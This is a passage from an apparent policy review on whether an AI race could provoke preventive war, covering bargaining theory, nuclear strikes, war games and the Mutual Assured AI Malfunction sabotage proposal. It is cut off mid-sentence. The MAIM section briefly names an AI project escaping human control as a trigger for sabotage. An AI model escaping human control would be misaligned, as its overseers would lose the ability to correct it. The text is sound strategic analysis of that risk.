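Some kinds of uncertainty don't make war more likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper on how states judge changes in power, drops the usual assumption that governments know how large a coming shift will be. Instead, governments estimate it from past and present capabilities and revise the estimate over time. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than the standard models predict.

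The two findings are compatible because they concern different unknowns. Doubt about whether a rival already has a secret programme makes an attack more likely, while doubt about how far its known programme will get is a reason to wait. Governments watching AI have both kinds of doubt. Predictions of what the next models will bring vary so widely that a cautious leader would hesitate to start a war over any one forecast.

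### What nuclear weapons change

Fearon returned to the subject thirty years later with an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so a lead in AGI doesn't justify a pre-emptive attack or a headlong arms race.

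To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. Even a very capable AI system could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

The defender could add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even a near-perfect missile defence would not make the attacker safe, because the defender could smuggle bombs across the border or send them by sea.

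Fearon uses North Korea to show what a small nuclear arsenal can do. Its economy is tiny beside those of the United States, China and South Korea, and before nuclear weapons existed, a country in its position would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Now it is fairly safe from invasion, and it would remain so even if AGI made another country vastly richer.

In terms of the worked example, nuclear weapons keep the declining state's share of what it values most from falling below a certain level. However far it falls behind in AI, it can still inflict unacceptable damage on a state that invades it or demands its surrender. Its share of lesser stakes can fall much further. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory, and that better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also expects delays between a new military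 idea and its use, because factories have to produce the weapons and soldiers must learn to use them. Those delays would slow the shift in power and leave more room for a deal.

Powell's own model of preventive war also suggests that nuclear weapons make restraint more likely. In this model, war permanently destroys a fraction of the stake, and the declining state makes the offers. If both states are patient, war breaks out when the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by the surviving fraction, exceeds the fraction destroyed. A war that would destroy a fifth of the stake makes sense only if the chance of winning will shift by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. A nuclear war would clearly destroy at least that much. A limited strike or a covert operation might destroy less, as long as the attacker could be confident that it would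 stay limited.

Much of Fearon's essay concerns machines that nobody has built, and he presents several of his judgements as guesses. His argument about complexity and testing is convincing for a planned nuclear first strike. He is less sure about cyberattacks and says he does not know whether AGI could realistically disable a rival's military communications without warning. He thinks that in an intense crisis, each side's fear that the other might strike first could still start a war that neither had planned.

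Patell and Guest warn that a government might attack because it is mistaken about what AI can do. Kreps and colleagues, as editors of a collection, draw the same warning from an essay by Karl Mueller. Fearon's argument will prevent an attack only to the extent that the governments concerned accept it.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The Soviet Union was behind but expected to catch up, so the leader, the United States, had a declining advantage and a motive for preventive war.

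General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Preventive attack had supporters in the armed forces and outside government, but President Truman never adopted the idea. In 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, he publicly rejected preventive war, and the air force suspended a general who had advocated it.

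The theory can explain much of this restraint, because the American nuclear monopoly gave only a limited military advantage. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, and a team of specialists needed about two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that the attack would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Red Army from overrunning much of Western Europe. War at that point would have been long and very destructive, and the United States could not have been certain of winning.

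American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, about four years too late. The secret Soviet programme thus ended in the kind of accomplished fact that Debs and Monteiro describe, although the United States had not attacked on suspicion. Many Americans also thought that a surprise attack on a recent ally would be wrong. That objection probably mattered a good deal, though the models can include it only as another disadvantage of war.

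The Soviet Union, which was behind the United States in nuclear weapons, chose to race and steal rather than attack. Within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American project, passed detailed designs to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet device was a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Attacking the United States would have made little sense because Soviet aircraft had no practical way to destroy the American bomb factories. Racing offered a good chance of catching up within a few years, and in the meantime the American monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

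The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a deal on nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority that could punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing bombs first, then setting up controls.

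Each plan required the other side to make itself vulnerable first and trust the proposer to keep its word. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and neither proposal came into force. The Soviets had other reasons to refuse, including their dislike of foreign inspectors, but the disagreement over who should go first was a clear example of a commitment problem.

The temptation to attack first persisted after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying far enough ahead to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to ask whether they had a duty to start the war at the best moment. Powell treats this as a separate commitment problem, in which a state may attack even if deterrence works, because deterring a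 rival year after year costs more than a war that might remove the threat. Eisenhower did not act on the thought, but a government in a long and expensive AI race could reason similarly.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes

States have bombed other countries' nuclear facilities several times since then. The table leaves out attacks by countries that were already fighting a full-scale war with the target.

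| Strike | Attacker | Target | Which side attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | The leader |
| September 2007 | Israel | Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | The leader |
| June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Enrichment plants and other nuclear sites, Iran | The leaders |

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most experts believe it had them before 1981. In each case, a state that had the bomb, or almost certainly had it, attacked one that didn't because it feared losing its advantage. The attackers were not behind, but their behavior still fits the theory, which concerns any state whose position is about to get worse, whether it is currently ahead or behind.

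States that were behind have also attacked a leading rival's nuclear programme, but only in wars that had already begun. Iran bombed Osirak in September 1980, about a week after Iraq had invaded, and did little damage. Neither country had a bomb, but Iraq's programme was probably further along. In 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed.

The evidence behind the strikes was often incomplete, as Debs and Monteiro would expect. In 2007, American intelligence officials were confident that Syria was building a reactor but much less confident that it had a weapons programme. President Bush declined to attack the reactor, and Israel attacked it alone. In March 2025, the American director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. But Iran had enriched uranium well beyond the needs of a power station, which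 would have shortened the time it needed to make a weapon. Israel attacked in June, and the United States joined nine days later.

The strikes delayed the programmes they hit, but at least one made the problem worse. After the 1981 strike, Iraq moved to a larger and better hidden weapons programme, whose extent surprised inspectors ten years later. In the months after the 2025 strikes, international inspectors could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium. An attack that drives a programme into hiding increases the uncertainty that led the attacker to strike. The Syrian strike is the best counterexample, since Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor.

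Governments have considered such attacks more often than they have carried them out. American officials studied strikes on China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s and raised the idea of joint action with Moscow. In 1969, when China had a small arsenal, Soviet officials asked how Washington would react if they struck it, but neither country attacked.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, gathered cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policies were far apart. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that governments will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough by a particular country's bomb. The same shift in power can therefore alarm one government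 and not another; the United States, for example, did not attack Britain or France when they built their own nuclear weapons.

These findings should be applied to AI with caution, because the cases are few and the countries whose facilities were bombed in peacetime could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. They do suggest considering whether the leading state might attack, as well as the one behind. If China were about to overtake the United States, American leaders would have the kind of motive that Israel had for bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981, and by Fuhrmann and Kreps's measures they would be more likely to consider an attack than Chinese leaders would be if the positions were reversed. But China, unlike Iraq, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

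## How likely is an attack over AI?

A military attack to stop a rival's AI programme is unlikely, but the danger would grow if leaders believed that AI could quickly give one state a permanent advantage. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) reaches roughly this conclusion after analysing three scenarios, and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Other analysts, especially Hendrycks and colleagues, are far more worried. The disagreement is largely about how much AI could change the balance of power, and whether it could free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation.

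### What would make a state attack

Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes all four from the revised version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

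Leaders face the most pressure to attack when they expect a shift in power to be large, fast and lasting. Powell's condition covers size and speed, but a large, sudden advantage may not last. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that outclassed every other warship, and Germany began building its own version the next year. A state that expects to catch up that quickly has little reason to start a war.

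How long an AI lead lasts will depend partly on how fast AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces. If it spreads slowly, Clark writes, states that are behind may feel they have time to catch up. An attack would be more likely if AI could improve itself and quickly change the military balance. The current lag between American and Chinese models is consistent with slower change, as are the delays Fearon expects before armed forces can use a new idea.

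The likelihood of an attack also depends on whether it would work. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips that are slow to replace, but the developer might have copies of its model elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how they built it. Strikes could cause a serious delay if AGI requires a few enormous data centres, but an attacker would have fewer targets worth hitting if AGI depends more on better algorithms.

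For this reason, Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development across many protected data centres with spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) go further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, arguing that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. Their strategy calls for an AI industry that can survive disruption and for defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

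A rival would gain little from attacking an AI programme that could survive the attack. But protecting a programme takes time, and a rival that expects to lose its chance might attack sooner. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before Iraq had loaded it with fuel, partly because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material.

A rival could hurt American AI without striking American territory by blockading Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from the island, whose status is disputed. A Chinese blockade would cut American developers off from most of their new chips. Chinese developers would lose less because they already cannot legally buy the best ones. However, existing American data centres would keep running, and the blockade could lead to a war with the United States. A blockade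 would make more sense in a long competition than in the last months before a breakthrough.

The expense and risk of an attack vary greatly with the method. A covert cyber operation is cheap and easy to deny but may delay a programme by only weeks, whereas a missile strike on a data centre would do more damage and almost certainly bring retaliation. The attacker would also have to consider lost trade, its allies' reaction and the danger that a limited strike would become a general war.

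These costs deter leaders less if they think conflict is inevitable. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and should come soon. Burdette and Demelash apply the same logic to a rival that would make excessive demands once it was stronger, even if it never attacked.

A simple calculation, which is not part of their study, shows how the four variables combine. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's programme would bring a lasting advantage, *L* the loss if it did, and *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it. Let *C* be the cost of the resulting war, and *w* the chance of an equally costly war later if there is no attack now. If fighting now would replace the later war, an attack makes sense when *psL > (1 − w)C*.

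Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.4. If leaders expect no later war, the loss they fear must be more than five times what they would lose by fighting. That threshold falls to two and a half times if they think a later war has an even chance of happening.

A war between nuclear powers could do as much harm as the loss it was meant to prevent, since either could end a country's existence as an independent state. With the same values of *p* and *s*, an attack would make sense only if leaders thought a later war was more than 80% likely. A covert operation with little risk of retaliation has a much lower *C*, which makes sabotage a more likely response than an air strike.

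### Why the leader may be more likely to attack

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Their four variables suggest several reasons. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast of what AGI can do, while a state that already has AGI can see how valuable it is. The state with AGI may also be able to use it to plan a more effective attack and protect itself from retaliation, which would raise *s* and lower *C*. The strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran are consistent with this view, since the attackers were ahead.

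A state that is behind has a further reason to act before the leader reaches AGI if it expects the leader to attack its AI programme afterwards. A leader that wanted to keep the peace would therefore have to reassure its rivals both that it would not conquer them and that they could go on developing their own AI.

### What leaders would have to believe

In Burdette and Demelash's worst case, leaders have to believe that AGI will shift the balance of power decisively and irreversibly, leaving them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction. They also have to believe that force can prevent this without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. A government could be very alarmed by a rival's AI and still not attack, because it doubted that force could prevent the shift without starting such a war.

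Many leaders may not hold even the first belief. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence and little concrete evidence of it, will probably dismiss it as science fiction. That complacency would make them slower to deal with the risk of losing control of AI, but also less likely to start a preventive war.

Chinese officials may be more sceptical than American ones that large language models will lead to superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, reports that a larger share of influential people doubt this in China than in the United States. It also says China will probably follow American progress closely, since American laboratories are probably not secure enough to keep their technical work secret. Chinese scepticism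 could therefore disappear fairly quickly if American models started to do things that sceptics had thought impossible.

Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become helps them to prepare, but could also give them a reason to attack. Keeping quiet is still a poor solution, because a government that learned the truth late would have less time to negotiate or strengthen its defences. Briefing leaders on AI's limits as well as its potential would be more useful.

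Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win an easy victory over a great power, because the other side would adapt and AGI would face many of the problems that make decisive victories rare today. If policymakers accept this argument, preventive wars over AGI should be unlikely. But Karl Mueller's 2025 essay, in the RAND and Perry World House collection that also includes Fearon's, points out that they may overestimate AGI.

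### Could an AI lead overcome nuclear deterrence?

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch, block the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examine how AI could help with each. They doubt that AI could do any of them well enough to end deterrence between major nuclear powers.

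Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and a modern submarine is often quieter than the sea around it. AI could combine faint signals from many underwater microphones, drones and satellites, and pick out patterns that human analysts would miss. But it cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor. The defender can also make its submarines quieter, use decoys that imitate their sound, and keep them in waters its own navy protects.

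Missiles on trucks are easier to see but can move before a strike arrives. AI could search satellite images much faster than people can, which would shorten the time between finding a launcher and hitting it. The defender can hide launchers in tunnels, move them more often, build dummies and jam radar satellites. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile missiles without a confirmed launcher kill. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but China and Russia are also far better at hiding their missiles than Iraq was.

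An attacker might instead use an AI-built cyberweapon against the systems that carry launch orders. Nuclear states isolate these systems from public networks and keep several backups, including radio stations and aircraft. They can also arrange for retaliation without an order from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead. These arrangements protect deterrence but make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

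AI could help missile defences track warheads and distinguish them from decoys. Distinguishing them is especially difficult in space, where a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. Even with better software, a defender would still need enough interceptors in the right places. The United States has only 44 ground-based interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, and if it built more, a rival could add warheads and decoys.

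The standard for success is also extremely high. Suppose that a rival has 300 usable warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one. On average, three would still get through, and the chance of stopping all 300 would be only about 5%. Even at 99.9% per warhead, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one got through.

This calculation assumes that an attacker must deal with each warhead separately, and the strongest case against the sceptics starts from the possibility that this is wrong. A hidden flaw in a command system could disable many weapons at once. Several imperfect measures could also work together. If an attacker destroyed 90% of the 300 warheads on the ground, blocked the launch of 90% of the rest and intercepted 90% of those that remained, an average of 0.3 warheads would get through. An AI that sped up military research might improve all three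 measures at the same time.

Cold War history gives this argument some support. For years the US Navy could use microphones on the seabed to follow many Soviet missile submarines, and Soviet leaders did not know how exposed their submarines were. They learned more from John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for them, and later built quieter submarines. A government is unlikely to develop countermeasures for a weakness it doesn't know about, and a rival with a secret AI lead might find weaknesses that nobody else had noticed.

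AI might also produce a weapon that nobody has thought of. Jim Mitre of RAND told the US Senate in 2025 that AGI could lead to a "decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). He gave the example of a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind. But the victim could still have nuclear missiles.

The sceptics have the better argument about a deliberate attack, mainly because, as Fearon pointed out, nobody could rehearse one under real conditions. The other side's argument is more persuasive as a reason for the weaker state to worry, because that state cannot prove its deterrent is safe from methods it has never seen.

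### How fear can drive policy

States have often reacted to threats to their deterrent long before those threats were real. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences. In 2018 President Putin responded by presenting several new Russian nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, although the United States had too few interceptors to stop more than a small part of Russia's arsenal. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly criticised American plans for a much larger missile shield, Golden Dome, as destabilising, although the shield did not yet exist.

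A government worried about a rival's AI could build more warheads or prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack. These steps fall well short of a preventive war, but being ready to launch that quickly leaves less time to discover a false alarm. An AI lead could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never came close to taking away the other side's ability to retaliate.

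Some governments might also take greater risks to stop the leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that states might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The paper describes this as especially likely if the rival's AI is clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one.

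The Cuban missile crisis is evidence that leaders will risk nuclear war over a shift in power. But President Kennedy rejected the air strikes that several advisers recommended. He chose a naval blockade and then a deal in which the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. If leaders treated an AI breakthrough the same way, threats and hard bargaining would be more likely than an immediate attack.

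### What players do when one side gets ahead

No state has yet faced a rival with AGI, so researchers have used role-playing exercises to explore what might happen. RAND's Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. The players discuss a crisis and recommend a response.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one such exercise. The players first learned from American intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then said it had already crossed a threshold for AGI and asked the government for help.

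The players often wanted to race. They recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and discussed giving American laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. Players who expected such an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though that meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

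Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter China's progress, while those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Burdette and Demelash's framework would predict these differences. But the players brought their own beliefs to the game, so it is hard to tell whether believing in a first-mover advantage made them more aggressive or whether people who already favoured a hard line were more inclined to believe in it.

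In a more chaotic crisis, governments may not know who is responsible. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran another exercise in the series four times and found that the players' responses depended on whom they believed to be behind the attack (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, 2025). In a real crisis, a government could wrongly blame a foreign state for an AI accident and retaliate against it.

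Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game, covers the development of AI over several years. Typically, four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years.

A race usually develops between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Players try to gather as many researchers and chips, and as much data, as they can. Chip supply interruptions slow AI development without stopping it, and make relations between the teams less stable. This is a reason to doubt that attacking Taiwan's chip industry would solve a rival's problem for long.

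*Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (Axios, 2025) reports that, in the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers have become more concerned about this outcome over time.

The results of Intelligence Rising appear to contradict Burdette and Demelash's view that the leader is more likely to attack, but the game's design may explain much of the difference. Players know the game is about transformative AI and can expect it to arrive, whereas a real government would have to decide whether to believe a forecast. The game is therefore better evidence of what governments might do once convinced than of how likely they are to become convinced. Attacks in the game are also reported only as happening "sometimes", and even an exact count would not give the probability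 of a real attack.

Players in war games don't risk their own country when they choose to attack, but this need not make them reckless. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied Cold War games in which American officials and experts played out international crises, and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Players may take retaliation seriously if the game makes it vivid enough.

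A harder problem is that the participants are seldom the people whose behaviour matters most. The players in Two Moonshots choose only the American response. So do those in RAND's 2026 exercise Cyber Surprise, in which China gains an AI advantage in cyber operations. Neither exercise can show how China's leaders would react to an American lead.

In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried to fill this gap with *Red Kraken*, an exercise in which an AI agent played the Chinese government. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government in a scenario set in the summer of 2027. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. It may imitate China's past conduct well, but an AI lead large enough to threaten China's survival would have no precedent in that record.

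*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, gives a further reason for caution. It compared 214 national security experts with language models in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly in the particular actions chosen, and in a nuclear crisis a difference over one action could decide whether there was a war.

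Role-play is more useful for finding problems than for estimating probabilities. Girven, a RAND researcher, describes the Day After AGI exercises as a way to bring structured feedback into a field that is still largely speculative. In one exercise, Two Moonshots, the players found they couldn't choose a sensible response without first judging the technical claims of a foreign government and an American company. A real president would have the same problem, and governments can start building the expertise to solve it before a crisis.

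## Can the threat of sabotage deter a bid for AI dominance?

The threat of sabotage could make a bid for AI dominance slower and more expensive, but it would probably not deter a government that thought dominance was within reach. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed the best-known plan for such deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in March 2025. No government has publicly adopted MAIM, so the debate about it relies on deterrence theory, nuclear history and a few role-playing exercises.

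### How MAIM would work

Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatened to give the rival lasting dominance or to escape human control. Hendrycks and colleagues expect other states to see either outcome as a threat to their survival. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. Today's AI-assisted research, which people still direct, would not trigger sabotage.

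The responses form an escalation ladder, ordered from mild to severe. A state would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the other government several chances to back down and lets the threatening state find out whether mild measures are enough.

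Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not anyone planned it. No state could trust a rival that alone controlled superintelligence, so every capable state has a motive for sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states also have the means. The best models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and their chips come through fragile supply chains. Fixing these weaknesses would take effort away from the race.

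Yet there is no public evidence that the United States or China has sabotaged the other's AI programme. Covert operations may have stayed secret, or neither government may see the danger as close. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, takes the second view in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that American officials expect to stay ahead, and that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a forecast of what states might do near a breakthrough than as a description of what they do now.

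Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the situation to be stable by itself. They recommend several measures to make it safer:

- Governments would discuss in advance which projects they find threatening and how they would respond.
- They would prepare cyber operations that could stop a project, so that missiles were not their only serious option.
- Developers would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
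- Governments would learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, and would leave the commercial services alone.
- Inspections, perhaps with the help of AI, would add to what governments learn from spying.

Governments would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals lost the ability to stop them.

### What deterrence requires

*Refining MAIM*, a paper published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the plan in detail. MIRI is a non-profit that wants the world to halt frontier AI development, but the paper is not a statement on behalf of the whole institute. It draws partly on Mazarr's earlier work to list seven conditions for successful deterrence. Most of them concern a red line, a threshold that triggers a response when a state crosses it.

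1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Its rivals can monitor the red line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. They have a credible ability to carry out their threat.
5. They have a credible will to do so.
6. The threatened loss is greater than what the state could gain.
7. The state takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

The list leaves out assurance, the other half of deterrence, which the MIRI essay mentions only as a subject for later work.

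### Drawing the red line

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The MIRI essay objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. If a state can quickly turn permitted work, such as automated programming, into a decisive weapon, its rivals have almost no margin for error.

Developers could also approach the line in small steps. They already use AI in their research and can hand over a little more of the work with each new model, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. They may move toward automated research without aiming to, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. Developers also can't fully predict what a model will be able to do, since better tools and further training can extend its abilities after its first tests.

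Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws also restrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work. They expect continuing talks to make the line clearer and, if talks fail, the first mild acts of sabotage to show that a state has crossed it.

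This is a fair answer for actions that everyone can recognise, such as a nationwide blackout. But the automation of research is gradual, so two governments could sincerely disagree about whether either had crossed a vague line.

The MIRI essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both are easier to see and to stop. But such a line would prevent advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits. It would also prohibit things the United States and China already do on a large scale, so each would have to give up existing programmes.

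### Seeing the line crossed

A government watching a rival's AI programme can miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold examines both errors in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). His example of the second is China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, which American officials might take for a rush to superintelligence.

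He sees four reasons why such mistakes are likely:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but progress may come from new algorithms or better use of data. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them.
- A breakthrough could happen faster than intelligence agencies can confirm it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working on advanced AI at once.
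- Spying can itself cause a crisis. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, and the rival may spread false information to hide how far it has got.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that one in twenty of the large projects an agency watches is a real bid for dominance. If the agency correctly identifies 90% of the real bids and wrongly flags 10% of the ordinary projects, about two in three of its alarms will be false. (These figures are hypothetical, and nobody knows how accurate such intelligence would be.)

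The United States and China could not monitor each other's AI development equally well. Arnold thinks China has the easier task because American laboratories are poorly protected, while Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to the state. China's open-weight models, which anyone can study, partly make up for this, but they reveal nothing about unreleased models.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but regard it as a danger of any race to superintelligence. Under MAIM, they argue, governments would have a reason to accept inspections, because the alternative would be sabotage based on guesswork. The MIRI essay argues that this reasoning is circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, yet it needs the threat to obtain the inspections that would let it see. The government could instead threaten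 something else the rival values, but that would be closer to blackmail, which governments usually resist.

### Responding in time

Even a government that recognised an intelligence recursion would need time to stop it. The MIRI essay warns that a recursion might move too fast for that, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

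Climbing the escalation ladder takes time. Suppose a government needs three months to confirm what its rival is doing and another month to agree on a response. If the recursion takes a year, eight months remain for warnings, mild sabotage and negotiation. If it takes five months, only one month remains, and the government may feel it has to start near the top of the ladder. MAIM would therefore work best when progress was slow, which is also when a lead would be least likely to become permanent.

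### Stopping a project or only delaying it

Sabotage under MAIM is meant to deter mainly by denial, which means convincing a state that its project will fail. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens losses that would outweigh the gains from even a successful project. Denial is usually less dangerous, but it works only if failure is very likely.

The MIRI essay expresses doubt that sabotage could deter a bid for AI dominance. Developers track training closely and can go back to an earlier version of a model if something goes wrong. An attack on hardware would have to reach different kinds of equipment at many sites before the operators reacted. Even Stuxnet, a successful attack, probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the role-playing exercises the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed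 both programmes but did not stop them.

Sabotage has to be more reliable to deter a state when the prize is larger. Suppose that a state values winning the race at 10, a failed attempt at −1 and staying out at 0. Sabotage would then need more than a 91% chance of stopping the state to deter it from racing. If being stopped also brought a punishment valued at −20, a chance of about 32% would be enough. For this reason, the MIRI essay predicts that MAIM will shift from denial towards punishment, including attacks on targets outside AI, which would greatly increase the risk of war.

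Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might also choose safer methods if it knew that fully automated research was the most likely to provoke an attack. A rival that refused to talk and ignored several warnings would reveal its intentions, and other states could prepare for worse.

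A delay can also matter more than the MIRI essay suggests. Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, so sabotage that delayed American developers by six months would remove nearly all of their lead, provided Chinese developers were not delayed too.

### Will, and the danger of causing a war

Physical attacks would be hard to threaten credibly. Mazarr points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Even to order a smaller strike, a leader would have to risk nuclear retaliation while relying on uncertain intelligence. The threat of covert sabotage is more credible because both countries' cyber forces already prepare to disrupt their rivals' technology.

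In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Wildeford also doubt that governments have the foresight to act before it is too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many American security analysts already understand what is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert.

In a later essay for IAPS, Delaney divided the argument for MAIM into three claims and estimated how likely each was, given the ones before it:
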